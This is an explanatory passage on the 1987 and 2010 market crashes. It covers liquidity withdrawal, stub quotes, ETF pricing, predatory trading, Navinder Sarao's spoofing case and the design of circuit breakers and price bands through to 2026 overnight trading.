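The ten firms might have stopped trading at once because they were all watching the E-mini, rather than because their limits were similar. A single fall there could have stopped them all without one firm's exit leading to another's. The interviews fit this explanation at least as well, since firms said they were responding to the sudden fall across the market. Both causes probably contributed, but separating them would require knowing each firm's limits and exactly when it stopped.

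### From missing quotes to trades at a penny

After assessing the risks, some firms widened the gap between the prices at which they would buy and sell. Others offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market entirely. Some switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold as prices fell, so their staff could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded.

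As a group, high-frequency traders in shares traded more as volume rose, and like most other participants, they were net sellers while the whole market was falling. When the indices began to recover and individual shares broke down, some of these firms kept trading, while others cut back or stopped. A firm that keeps trading can also make things worse if it mostly takes other people's bids.

Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) studied other flash crashes in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* and found that high-frequency traders used up liquidity when it was most needed, even where the exchange rewarded them for supplying it. Slower traders bought at the low prices instead. This doesn't show what any particular firm did on 6 May, but it suggests that the number of high-frequency traders who stayed in the market is a poor measure of how much they helped.

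Orders from ordinary investors then added to the selling on the exchanges. US retail brokers usually send their customers' orders to dealers called internalisers, who fill many of them by buying from or selling to the customer directly, so those orders never reach an exchange. During the crash, many internalisers stopped doing this and sent most or all of the orders to the exchanges, where the sell orders competed for the few bids left.

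Many of the retail orders were stop-loss orders, which had turned into market orders as prices fell. A customer who wanted to sell a $40 share at $36 could end up selling it for pennies.

When the ordinary bids ran out, some of these orders reached stub quotes. A stub quote is a bid or offer placed far from the market price only to satisfy a duty to quote. Market makers who had to show prices to buy and sell at all times could meet this duty with a bid of one cent and an offer near $100,000. Nobody expected to trade at these prices, but if a one-cent bid is the only bid left, the exchange's computer executes a market order to sell against it.

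The trades at around $100,000 happened when somebody sent a market order to buy and there were no ordinary offers to sell. Heavy selling can't explain the lack of offers, because more sellers would have made buying easier. The firms that normally quoted prices in those shares must have withdrawn both their bids and their offers.

Only a small part of trading took place at extreme prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors traded about 2 billion shares, worth over $56 billion, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. In the same 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 price. For comparison, InvestmentNews' *Biggest loser in May 6 plunge?*, an account of the regulators' preliminary findings, reports more than 17 million trades between 2:00 and 3:00.

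The 98% figure is reassuring about the market as a whole, but less so about small or thinly traded securities, because the largest companies' shares dominate the total. The remaining 2% of 2 billion shares is still 40 million shares. The cancellations also left many bad trades in place. Somebody who sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37 lost more than a third of the share's value within minutes, but the trade stood because the price was well inside the 60% limit.

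Most prices had returned to sensible levels by about 3:00, as firms finished their checks and resumed trading. But the effects may have lasted longer for some companies. In *The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality*, Kulchania and colleagues (2013) studied shares in which Nasdaq or NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange owned by the New York exchange's parent company, had cancelled trades. These shares had negative abnormal returns on both 6 and 7 May, meaning they did worse than the market's movements would predict. Investors may have valued them less after learning how badly they could trade in a crisis. Or they may have been the kind of shares that nervous investors avoid.

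### Why exchange-traded funds suffered most

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of shares or other assets, and investors trade its units like a company's shares. About 70% of the securities with cancelled trades were ETFs, which is surprising at first because a basket should be less volatile than the shares in it.

ETFs were a convenient way to exit the market quickly. InvestmentNews reported that regulators were examining whether institutions had sold them to reduce their exposure, as they might have sold index futures.

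The second problem was pricing ETFs, which depends on believable share prices. A market maker in an ETF normally calculates what the fund's basket of shares is worth, quotes close to that value, and hedges by trading the shares or a future. Arbitrageurs also rely on share prices to keep the fund's price in line with its holdings, much as they do with index futures. If five of the 50 shares in an equally weighted fund trade at a penny, the calculated value of the basket drops by about 10%, though nothing has happened to the companies. A market maker who cannot tell which prices are real has good reason to stop quoting the fund.

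Even SPY, the largest fund that tracked the S&P 500, fell further than its index. In preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), SPY was down 4.45% on the day at 2:40 and the index was down 4.35%. At their lows between 2:45 and 2:47, SPY was down 10.12% and the index 8.58%. The two may have reached them at slightly different moments, which would account for some of the gap.

ETFs may also have spread the fall before becoming the securities worst affected by it. Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2012) found that arbitrage passes shocks from ETF prices to the shares the funds hold, making those shares more volatile. Their evidence is also consistent with ETFs having helped carry the shock from futures to shares on 6 May. As in 1987, arbitrage could spread losses between markets while it worked, and its failure could also do harm.

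### Did fragmented trading make the shortage worse?

By 2010, investors could trade the same share on many exchanges and private trading systems. Madhavan (2012) argued in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* that this fragmentation made prices more sensitive to a sudden shortage of buyers. If buyers want 1,000 shares in total but have spread their bids equally over ten exchanges, a seller who reaches only one exchange finds bids for 100. Good links between exchanges would fix this, but they are imperfect, especially when prices change quickly.

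Madhavan measured fragmentation by how widely investors spread their trading in each security across exchanges, and by how often different exchanges had the best quote. Fragmentation was higher in larger companies' shares, and in shares that traders often bought or sold through "intermarket sweep" orders, which an exchange executes immediately without first checking for better prices elsewhere. By both measures, securities that were more fragmented before the crash tended to have more extreme price movements during it.

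This is useful evidence because Madhavan measured fragmentation before the crash, so the crash could not have caused it. However, fragmented shares may have differed in other ways, such as depending more on the kind of fast trading firm that paused. Fragmentation also can't explain why ETFs did worse than ordinary shares, since ETFs were less fragmented. Madhavan attributed their losses to distorted share prices, which confused arbitrageurs.

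Borkovec, Domowitz and colleagues (2010), in *Liquidity and Price Discovery in Exchange-Traded Funds*, also studied why ETF prices stopped reflecting the funds' value. They blamed the collapse in liquidity and did not find support for a failure of market structure. This conflicts only partly with the fragmentation explanation, because fragmentation could have thinned the bids on each exchange without being the reason they disappeared.

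### Slow trading, suspended routing and late data

Investigators also considered three problems at the exchanges. The first was the New York Stock Exchange's slow-trading mode. When orders threatened to move a share's price too far too quickly, the exchange stopped automatic trading in that share, usually for between a fraction of a second and a minute or so, to give its floor traders time to find matching buyers or sellers. Other exchanges could keep trading, and critics argued that sell orders went there and ran through much thinner order books.

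The New York exchange's slow mode could have hurt some shares. But Kulchania and colleagues found that the exchange's share of trades rose during the crash, which suggests that liquidity fell faster on other exchanges. ETFs did not trade on the New York exchange's floor, so the slow mode could have affected them only indirectly, by disrupting prices in the shares they held.

Some exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca. US rules normally prevent an exchange from executing an order at a worse price than another exchange displays, but they allow it to ignore an exchange whose systems respond too slowly. Nasdaq used this exception against Arca, which was an important market for ETFs. Sell orders at Nasdaq could then execute below Arca's bids, although brokers could still send orders to Arca directly.

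The last problem was that some of the New York exchange's quotes were late reaching the public data feed, which combines prices from all the exchanges. Many fast traders paid for direct feeds that were more up to date. But firms that compared the two feeds to check for errors could see a mismatch and pause, so the delay may have driven away some of the most careful firms.

SEC and CFTC staff did not find that any of these problems played a dominant role. The problems could still have added to one another, because each made it harder to find a buyer or trust a price, and a firm deciding whether to restart at 2:47 p.m. might have faced all of them at once.

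## Whether anyone intended the crashes

People often call the two crashes unintended, which can mean that nobody tried to cause a crash, that nobody foresaw one, that nobody tried to profit from other people's forced sales, or that nobody was at fault. The first can be true even if the other three are false.

There is no good evidence that anyone intended to cause a crash in either year. Portfolio insurers in 1987 were selling for clients who still owned billions of dollars of shares, and the crash discredited their service. The mutual fund group in 2010 was hedging shares it already owned. Both still had more to sell as prices fell, so both would have done better if prices had held up.

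### Foresight and anticipatory selling in 1987

The *Wall Street Journal*'s warning a week before the crash shows that some people foresaw the danger in 1987. But seeing that a crash could happen is much easier than predicting its timing or size. Portfolio insurers who expected a crash that week would have sold earlier, instead of falling billions of dollars behind the sales their models called for.

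Other traders predicted the insurers' sales and sold ahead of them. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms described these sellers as "aggressive trading-oriented institutions", a group that included hedge funds, investment banks, money managers and a few pension and endowment funds.

A broker that traded for itself as well as for customers could learn of a large customer order in one market and trade ahead of it in another. The Task Force thought regulators should review this opportunity, but it reached no definite conclusion. Trading ahead of a customer's order is more serious than guessing from public information that portfolio insurers will sell, because the broker is supposed to be working for the customer.

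### Predatory trading

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when traders know that somebody else has to sell. In the model, these traders sell too and buy back later. Their selling pushes the price lower than the forced sale alone would, so the forced seller gets less money.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows where the profit comes from. A share trades at $100. Every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by $1, and every 1,000 bought raise it by $1. A fund has to sell 10,000 shares. Another trader finds out and sells 5,000 first, borrowing the shares if necessary, then buys 5,000 back after the fund has finished.

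| | Fund sells alone | Another trader sells first |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's average price | $95 | $90 |
| Lowest price | $90 | $85 |
| Final price | $90 | $90 |
| Other trader's profit | | $50,000 |

The other trader sells at an average of $97.50 and buys back at $87.50. The $50,000 profit equals the fund's extra loss. The final price is the same with or without the predator, but the price overshoots by $5 when the predator trades. A trader who might have bought from the fund instead competes with it to sell, so Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that the market is illiquid when liquidity is most needed.

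They also show that a trader can profit by triggering the forced sale. Suppose the fund has to sell only if the price touches $95, perhaps because its lender will then demand repayment. Selling the other trader's 5,000 shares is just enough to push the price there. Without this trigger, the trader would have to buy the shares back at the prices it sold at and would make nothing.

Portfolio insurance was unusually exposed to this strategy because the sales it required grew as prices fell. On the estimates used earlier, anyone who pushed the market down by 1% would have added about $1.2 billion to the insurers' required sales. However, the Task Force traced the first falls to the trade deficit and the takeover bill, not to an attempt to trigger the insurers' selling.

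It is harder to say whether the institutions that sold ahead of the insurers were predators or just cautious. A pension fund that expects $8 billion of sales on Monday has a good reason to sell some shares on Friday, even if it has no plan to exploit anyone. Its sales lower the price just as much as a predator's would.

Records of each account's trades and holdings could help distinguish predatory traders from cautious investors. A predatory trader would tend to sell shortly before portfolio insurers' known or expected orders, perhaps borrow shares or sell more futures than it needed to hedge, and buy back as the insurers finished selling. A cautious investor would sell part of its holdings and wait until the market seemed safer before buying again. Buying back is not enough evidence by itself, because a cautious investor may also buy when shares look cheap. Messages showing that a trader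 knew about a particular order would be much stronger evidence.

Some traders may therefore well have sought to profit from others' forced trades in 1987, although those who sold "in anticipation of further market declines", as the Task Force put it, may only have been cautious.

People can reasonably be blamed for failures of foresight and design even if they didn't want the result. The insurers did what their clients had hired them to do, but their firms had sold protection that depended on finding buyers, without making sure there would be enough buyers if everyone used it. Pension funds that bought more shares because they felt insured made a similar mistake. The Task Force also blamed regulatory arrangements designed for separate markets, which left no single agency responsible for risks that spread between shares and futures.

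### The fund group's choice of selling rule in 2010

The fund group's stated aim on 6 May 2010, to hedge against a further fall, was ordinary. It is harder to explain why the group used a program that sold according to trading volume, with no price limit.

A hedger may have reason to leave out a price limit, because hedgers worry most about a continuing fall, and a strict limit removes the hedge in that case. Suppose the program had stopped selling once the E-mini was 3% below its starting price, with 40,000 contracts unsold. If the market had then fallen another 5% and stayed there, the missing hedge would have cost the group about $109 million.

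But the group had options between a strict limit and none. The program could have slowed down as prices fell, or sold no more than a fixed number of contracts a minute. A cap of 600 a minute would have spread the order over at least two hours and five minutes. The group had taken price and time into account, as well as volume, in its earlier sale of the same size, so it must have known such methods existed.

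The group could not have predicted how every other program would respond, but it should have known that a program set to ignore prices might sell at very bad ones. It had some incentive to be careful because bad prices cost it money, but it did not bear the losses of other investors who sold during the plunge. Its choice of rule looks careless, which is the best reason to reject the claim that nobody was at fault in 2010. Still, the group shouldn't be blamed for the whole crash, because the damage also depended on how thin the market was and how other firms had designed their programs.

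High-frequency traders also profited from selling before prices dropped. This is weak evidence of predation, because the order book was anonymous and the firms may only have been reacting to the few bids left. But one trader in the E-mini market was trying to make other traders' programs react.

### How Sarao's spoofing worked

Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis in London, partly from his home in Hounslow. Although he was his company's only employee, he traded 130,030 contracts two days before the 2010 crash, the fifth-highest volume of any E-mini trader, and made $876,823. These figures come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which settled the CFTC's civil case against him.

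Sarao made some of his money by spoofing, which means placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement by an FBI agent, LaBerta (2015), describes an example from 3 March 2014. Sarao placed an order to buy 2,000 contracts at 1,839.25, and within 0.2 seconds offered to sell 169 at 1,839.50. The large order made it look as if somebody badly wanted to buy. He sold 20 contracts and cancelled the large order less than a second later. About four seconds after his first attempt, he placed another large buy order, sold the remaining 149 contracts within a millisecond, and cancelled that order too.

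False sell orders can affect trading because traders see the total quantity waiting at each price but cannot tell which orders are genuine. Many traders expect the price to fall when sell orders far outnumber buy orders, and some programs calculate this imbalance automatically. A false sell order can therefore lead a program to sell or withdraw its bids. If that lowers the price, other programs may react to the fall even if they never processed the false order.

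Sarao's main technique was layering, placing several large sell orders at neighbouring prices. His program kept them at least three or four price steps above the best offer, and moved them within about half a second whenever the market moved. The orders were visible but very unlikely to trade. Of the 19,888 layered orders in the consent order, only 90 traded even in part. In a typical cycle, he sold contracts, used the false orders to push the price down, and bought the contracts back at a lower price.

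His intention to mislead is well documented. In early 2009 he emailed a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down, and complained that he was losing money when his spoof orders were filled. The futures exchange also questioned him about orders he had placed and cancelled before the market opened. By coincidence, it wrote to him on 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, that it expected traders to enter such orders in good faith. According to LaBerta, the trader later told his broker that he had called the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass".

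On that day, Sarao ran his layering program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern Time, which was unusually long for him. The program offered 3,000 contracts for sale, and 3,600 from about 2:13. According to the consent order, these made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders, and by 2:40 they nearly equalled all the visible buy orders. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also placed 135 other spoof orders of 188 or 289 contracts each, and cancelled 132 of them before any part could trade. He had switched off the layering program before the steepest part of the fall, but he had not entirely stopped spoofing.

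### The charges, the plea and the sentence

The Justice Department charged Sarao under seal in February 2015, and the CFTC sued him in April. British police arrested him in London on 21 April, almost five years after the flash crash. An indictment that September charged him with ten counts of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. After his extradition in November 2016, he pleaded guilty to the wire fraud and spoofing counts, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

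The spoofing count concerned orders he placed on 10 March 2014. The wire fraud count covered a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014, and he admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) that he made at least $12.9 million from it. The agreement's statement of facts describes his heavy spoofing on 6 May 2010 but doesn't mention the crash.

In the civil case, he agreed to give up the $12.9 million, pay a penalty of $25.7 million and never trade futures again. He also admitted every allegation in the CFTC's complaint, including that he had successfully manipulated E-mini prices on the day of the crash (CFTC 2016).

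On 28 January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced Navinder Sarao to the four months he had already spent in a London jail, plus a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). The original charges had carried a combined maximum of 380 years, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported. Prosecutors had asked for no more jail time for reasons that included his "extraordinary cooperation", his autism diagnosis and the loss of most of his trading profits to fraudsters, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader*. The light sentence is not evidence about whether he contributed to the crash.

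### Whether his orders caused the crash

The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which in turn contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The criminal complaint, in BrokeAndBroker's full-text copy, likewise describes the imbalance as one cause among others. Both claims are more limited than many headlines suggested. Sarao's admission adds little support for them, because he knew what he intended but had no special knowledge of how other traders' programs had responded.

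The regulators' 2010 report explained the crash without mentioning Navinder Sarao, but that doesn't clear him. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, who oversaw its report, told Treasury & Risk (*Trading abuses go unpunished*, 2015) that investigators had the full order book but did not look for spoofing.

In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) confirmed that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market, where Sarao placed his layered orders. Closer to the current price, the order book was fairly balanced. Several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances but no crash.

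They then estimated how such imbalances normally affect prices, using 34 days of trading and this regression:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁d(t−1) + ε(t)

Here r is the percentage change in price over five seconds, d is the number of sell orders minus buy orders at a given distance from the market in the previous five seconds, and ε is the part of the price change that the imbalance doesn't explain. At the prices where Sarao usually placed his orders, an extra 2,400 contracts for sale was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%). Even this effect was statistically significant only when the data included 6 May. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the last few minutes before the pause.

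That comparison is a little unfair to the government's case, because Sarao's orders were in the order book for more than two hours rather than five seconds. If the estimated effect, scaled up to the actual size of his orders, occurred in every five-second interval from 12:17 to 2:40, the total would be about 30 basis points, or 0.3%. This is still much too small to explain the crash directly, and all of it would have come before the steepest fall.

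The government's own figures also suggest small effects. On average, E-mini prices dropped by a little more than one tick (a quarter of a point) during each use of the layering program, which lasted roughly seven minutes. Between 2:32 p.m. and the pause on 6 May, they dropped by about 287 ticks.

The best reply is that an average over 34 days may be a poor guide to a market that was about to break. The same false orders could do more harm when real buyers were already scarce, especially if the orders persuaded some of those buyers to leave. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin accept that they cannot rule this out, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals the firms' programs used. They still think the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, because the unsettled market and the fund group's large, fast sale are enough to explain it.

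FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that Sarao had done the same thing thousands of times, so doing it again on 6 May doesn't show that it caused the crash. This is a good argument that spoofing wasn't enough to cause the crash by itself, but a weaker argument that it didn't contribute. The fund group had also sold 75,000 contracts before without a crash, and few people conclude that its sale on 6 May was harmless.

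Sarao's orders seem unlikely to have been necessary for the crash, but they quite possibly made it somewhat worse. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin also argue that neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen that his trading would have such an effect. His usual method supports their argument, since he aimed for small price moves, repeated the cycle many times a day and normally finished with no position.

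A small push can still cause a large fall in a market with strong feedback. In the simple model of a feedback loop, a push of 0.3% becomes a fall of 3% if the loop gain is 0.9. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the gain on 6 May. In this example, a trader could deliberately cause the first 0.3%, while other traders' rules produced the remaining 2.7%, which the trader neither wanted nor could have predicted.

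## How trading halts were designed after each crash

After both crashes, regulators relied mainly on circuit breakers, which halt or limit trading when prices move by more than a set amount. Regulators cannot prevent every spoofer, large order or bad trade report from moving prices, but circuit breakers are meant to keep the small falls these cause from growing into large ones.

### What a halt is for

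The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers in January 1988. It argued that a halt gives firms time to settle what they owe and check whether everyone is still solvent, which was in doubt on 20 October 1987. A halt also gives investors time to think and lets exchanges publish how far sell orders outnumber buy orders, which may attract buyers who think shares are cheap.

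The Task Force also hoped that trading halts would change what investors did long before a crash. If pension funds knew that trading would stop after a large fall, they would be less likely to believe they could sell huge amounts quickly, so fewer would adopt rules like portfolio insurance. That would reduce h, the selling that each 1% fall triggers, in the loop gain h × k. The other benefits of halts come mainly from lowering k, the effect of each sale on the price.

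The Task Force accepted that halts can disrupt hedging and trap investors who want to sell. But it argued that the markets had partly shut down in 1987 anyway, as order systems clogged, phone lines jammed, trading in individual shares was halted ad hoc and market makers stopped responding. It preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

A halt doesn't cancel the sales that a fall has already triggered. If a portfolio insurer's formula requires it to sell $1 billion when trading halts, it still has to sell $1 billion when trading resumes. Suppose prices fall by 2% and the loop gain is 0.8, so that triggered selling adds another 1.6%. Without a halt, the total fall would eventually reach 10%. If a halt at this point brings in enough buyers to cut the gain to 0.5, the remaining rounds add only 1.6%, for a total of 5.2%. But if the halt frightens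 buyers away and the gain rises to 1, each further round adds another 1.6% and the fall doesn't settle.

### Why buyers may need a halt

Greenwald and Stein (1991), who had both worked on the Task Force's staff, explained in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* why buyers might hold back even when shares look cheap. An investor who sends a market order doesn't know what price it will get, while a limit order controls the price but cannot depend on everything that other people's trades will reveal before it executes. This matters little on a quiet day, but when a huge volume of selling arrives, the price can move a long way between an investor's decision to buy and the purchase itself. Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk.

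A simplified example, which is not their model, shows how much it could matter. In a standard formula for cautious investors,

shares bought = expected profit per share / (c × variance of that profit)

where c measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose an investor thinks that a share is worth $100, give or take $5, and can buy it for exactly $90. The variance is 5² = 25. Now suppose the purchase price is also uncertain, at $90 give or take $10. If the two uncertainties are independent, the variance is 25 + 100 = 125, and the investor buys only a fifth as much for the same expected profit. If every buyer reacted like this, a given amount of selling would lower the price five times as far.

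An exchange can reduce this risk by reopening with an auction. It collects orders during the halt and then executes them all at a single price. Suppose that investors have entered orders to sell 1,000 shares at any price, and that these bids arrive during the halt:

| Bid | Shares wanted | Total wanted at this price or higher |
|---|---|---|
| $95 | 300 | 300 |
| $92 | 400 | 700 |
| $90 | 500 | 1,200 |

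The auction price is $90, the highest price at which buyers want all 1,000 shares. The investor who bid $95 also pays $90. In continuous trading, that investor might have paid $95 and then watched the price drop. If the other bids had arrived a minute too late, the remaining 700 shares would have gone to whatever lower bids were in the order book. An auction therefore makes it safer to bid early and gives slower buyers time to take part.

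The UK Government Office for Science's review *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* reports that Greenwald and Stein thought the basic purpose of a circuit breaker should be to make value buyers more responsive. They concluded only that "properly designed" halts "may help" a market absorb a large volume of trading. A halt that ends before buyers have learned anything useful would leave most of the transactional risk in place.

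Investors can also use a halt to check whether there is any bad news. In the simplified version of Gennotte and Leland's model, reducing the share of a fall that investors attribute to bad news from 90% to 80% lowers the loop gain from 1.2 to 0.6. A halt could have the opposite effect if investors take it as confirmation that something is seriously wrong. Longer halts give buyers more time to arrive, but people who need to sell risk the price changing while they wait.

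### Why a common halt differs from private pauses

When trading firms paused their own programs in 2010, they withdrew their bids while other people's sell orders kept arriving. A halt that applies to everyone stops the selling too, and its common reopening time helps market makers return together. In the earlier example of ten market makers, a firm that restarts alone faces a 40% fall in price, while ten firms that restart together face a 4% fall, so each has a good reason to wait for the others.

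A trading halt works only if it covers every closely linked market. If New York stops trading shares while Chicago keeps trading futures, investors who want to sell will go to Chicago when arbitrageurs are no longer buying there. Arbitrageurs also stopped buying futures when the DOT order system failed in 1987.

### From points to percentages

According to the SEC (2011), the New York Stock Exchange adopted its market-wide halts, Rule 80B, in October 1988 as part of a joint effort with other share and futures markets. Trading in shares, index futures and index options would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for another two hours if the fall reached 400 points. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Will Allow Trading Halts if Prices Plunge* reported that a similar fall in the main S&P 500 future would also trigger halts.

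With the Dow near 2,000, where it had settled after the crash, 250 points was a fall of about 12.5%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a much smaller fall. By the time the SEC urged exchanges to loosen the rule, a drop of only 4.1% was enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges shortened the halts in 1996 and raised the thresholds in 1997:

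| Date | Fall in a day | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow down 250 points | 1 hour |
| | Dow down 400 points | 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Dow down 250 points | 30 minutes |
| | Dow down 400 points | 1 hour |
| January 1997 | Dow down 350 points | 30 minutes |
| | Dow down 550 points | 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10% | Up to 1 hour, but none after 2:30 p.m. |
| | Dow down 20% | Up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day after 2:00 p.m. |
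| | Dow down 30% | Rest of the day |
| Approved in May 2012 | S&P 500 down 7% | 15 minutes, but none after 3:25 p.m. |
| | S&P 500 down 13% | 15 minutes, but none after 3:25 p.m. |
| | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |

Markets first used the halts on 27 October 1997. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* reports that the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m. and reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30, which ended the session half an hour early. The index had fallen only 7.2%. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports that the SEC wanted halts only for "a severe one-day decline of historic proportions", and in April 1998 it approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which the exchanges would convert into points every quarter to keep them in line with the market.

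Another New York exchange rule, 80A, restricted index arbitrage after much smaller price moves. The Los Angeles Times (1996) described it as a "collar" on computerised program trades. Once the Dow dropped 50 points, programs could sell only after a small rise in price, and once it rose 50 points, they could buy only after a small fall. By March 1996, 50 points was less than 1% of the index.

The collar was meant to stop arbitrageurs from carrying falls in the futures market into share prices. But it could also drive arbitrageurs out of the futures market, as the failure of DOT had done. The collar therefore seems to have been based more on public criticism of program trading than on the 1987 trading records. The exchange abolished it in 2007.

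### Why no market-wide halt stopped the 2010 crash

At its lowest point on 6 May 2010, the Dow was 9.16% below its previous close. The lowest threshold for a trading halt was 10%, and Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told a Senate subcommittee that the fall was too small to trigger one.

The 1998 rules also depended on the time of day. After 2:30 p.m., a 10% fall didn't stop trading. Only a 20% fall did, and it closed the markets until the next day. The Dow reached its low at 2:47, so the markets would have stayed open even if it had fallen another percentage point.

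A rule based on an index also couldn't protect individual shares. Accenture could trade at one cent while the index was recovering, because no US rule at the time halted trading in a single share across all exchanges when its price moved too fast.

### New limits on individual shares

After 2010, regulators and exchanges added protections at several points in the loop:

| Measure | What it interrupts |
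|---|---|
| Five-minute pause in a single share | A sharp fall that sets off stop-loss sales and leads market makers to withdraw |
| Price bands for each share | Trades at extreme prices, which can trigger other orders |
| Lower market-wide thresholds | Selling that spreads between futures, funds and shares |
| Ban on stub quotes | Market orders that reach one-cent bids when ordinary bids run out |
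| Clearer cancellation rules | Buyers' withdrawal for fear that exchanges will cancel their purchases |
| Pre-trade risk checks | Faulty or oversized orders that start a fall |

None of these directly limits h, because investors can still follow rules that require them to sell after prices fall.

The single-share pause came first, in June 2010. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange and trading system had to stop trading it for five minutes. HousingWire quoted Schapiro as saying that all markets would pause simultaneously. The New York exchange's slow-trading mode, by contrast, had applied only on that exchange.

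The pause started only after a trade at an extreme price. A share could drop from $40 to one cent in a single trade, and the pause would protect only later sellers.

In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit-up/limit-down, which prevents trades outside a moving price band centered roughly on the share's average price over the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original widths as 5% either side for shares in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of large companies, and for certain heavily traded funds. For other shares the band was 10% either side, and both widths doubled around the opening and close.

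Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes. The lower band is $40 × 0.95 = $38 and the upper band is $42. Heavy selling then pushes the lowest offer down to $38. Investors can still buy at $38, but no exchange may execute a trade at $37.99. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise, the listing exchange must declare a five-minute pause.

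The band still allows a lasting fall because it moves with the share price. If the share trades at around $38.50 for the next five minutes, the lower band drops to about $36.58. But a stop-loss order that reaches an empty order book has to wait for new buyers instead of executing at a penny. Because of the 15-second wait, a brief gap in the bids doesn't necessarily stop trading, whereas it could have triggered the 2010 pause.

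New quoting rules for market makers also effectively banned stub quotes, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*. The ban overlaps with the price bands, since a one-cent bid for a $40 share is far outside the band. The ban still helps because it requires market makers to show bids that somebody might want to accept. But it cannot make them quote large amounts or stay in the market when they no longer trust prices.

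The exchanges also made it clearer in advance which trades they would cancel, so market makers had less reason to avoid buying at low prices. Price bands reduce this problem further, because they would have prevented most of the trades that exchanges cancelled in 2010.

Unlike trading halts, pre-trade checks act before an order reaches the market. The SEC required brokers to have risk controls before giving customers access to the market. A broker's system might, for example, reject an order for 10 million shares from a customer who meant to type 10,000. These checks would probably not have stopped the 2010 sell program. It traded futures, which the SEC doesn't regulate. Its order was also deliberate, within the customer's means, and divided into small pieces.

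According to Kelley Drye, the SEC was still considering a single audit trail for orders and trades across US share markets when it approved the price bands. The Task Force had asked for something similar in 1988, after finding that the stock exchanges had no records showing which customer had made each trade and when.

### The market-wide halts since 2012

A committee that advised the SEC and CFTC after the flash crash recommended lower thresholds, shorter halts and a switch from the Dow to the S&P 500, the index that the E-mini and SPY track, according to the SEC (2011). The SEC approved the current thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% in May 2012, and its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made them permanent. The exchanges calculate all three from the previous day's close, and each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day.

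These rules would have stopped trading on 6 May 2010, but only after most of the five-minute fall. The S&P 500 was down about 4.4% at 2:40 p.m. and 8.6% at its lowest point a few minutes later, past the 7% threshold for a halt.

Halts in single shares could also interfere with the market-wide halt. The SEC (2011) asked whether many simultaneous pauses would leave the index out of date. Suppose that companies with 20% of the index's value have paused at prices 5% below the previous close, and the rest are down 7.3%. The published index is down by

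0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 7.3% = 6.84%

and trading continues, although the index would be down 7.3% if the paused shares had kept pace with the others. Shares that had not yet opened distorted the index in much the same way on the morning of 19 October 1987.

### Overnight trading from December 2026

Several US exchanges are extending trading to 23 hours a day, five days a week. The new overnight session runs from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. Eastern Time and was scheduled to start on 6 December 2026. *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) lists five exchanges with conditional approval, including Nasdaq and NYSE Arca. Fewer people trade at night, so a sale of the same size is likely to move prices further than it would during the day.

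The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) set temporary overnight price bands, which are much wider than the daytime ones and stay fixed all night. The exchanges calculate the bands from two prices, the official close at 4:00 p.m. and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher price. If a share closes at $40 and last sells for $38 as of 7:45 p.m., it can trade between $30.40 and $48 overnight.

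For shares that close at $1 or more, the bands are at least $3 from these starting prices, so a $10 share can fall by 30%. Funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's returns have proportionally wider bands.

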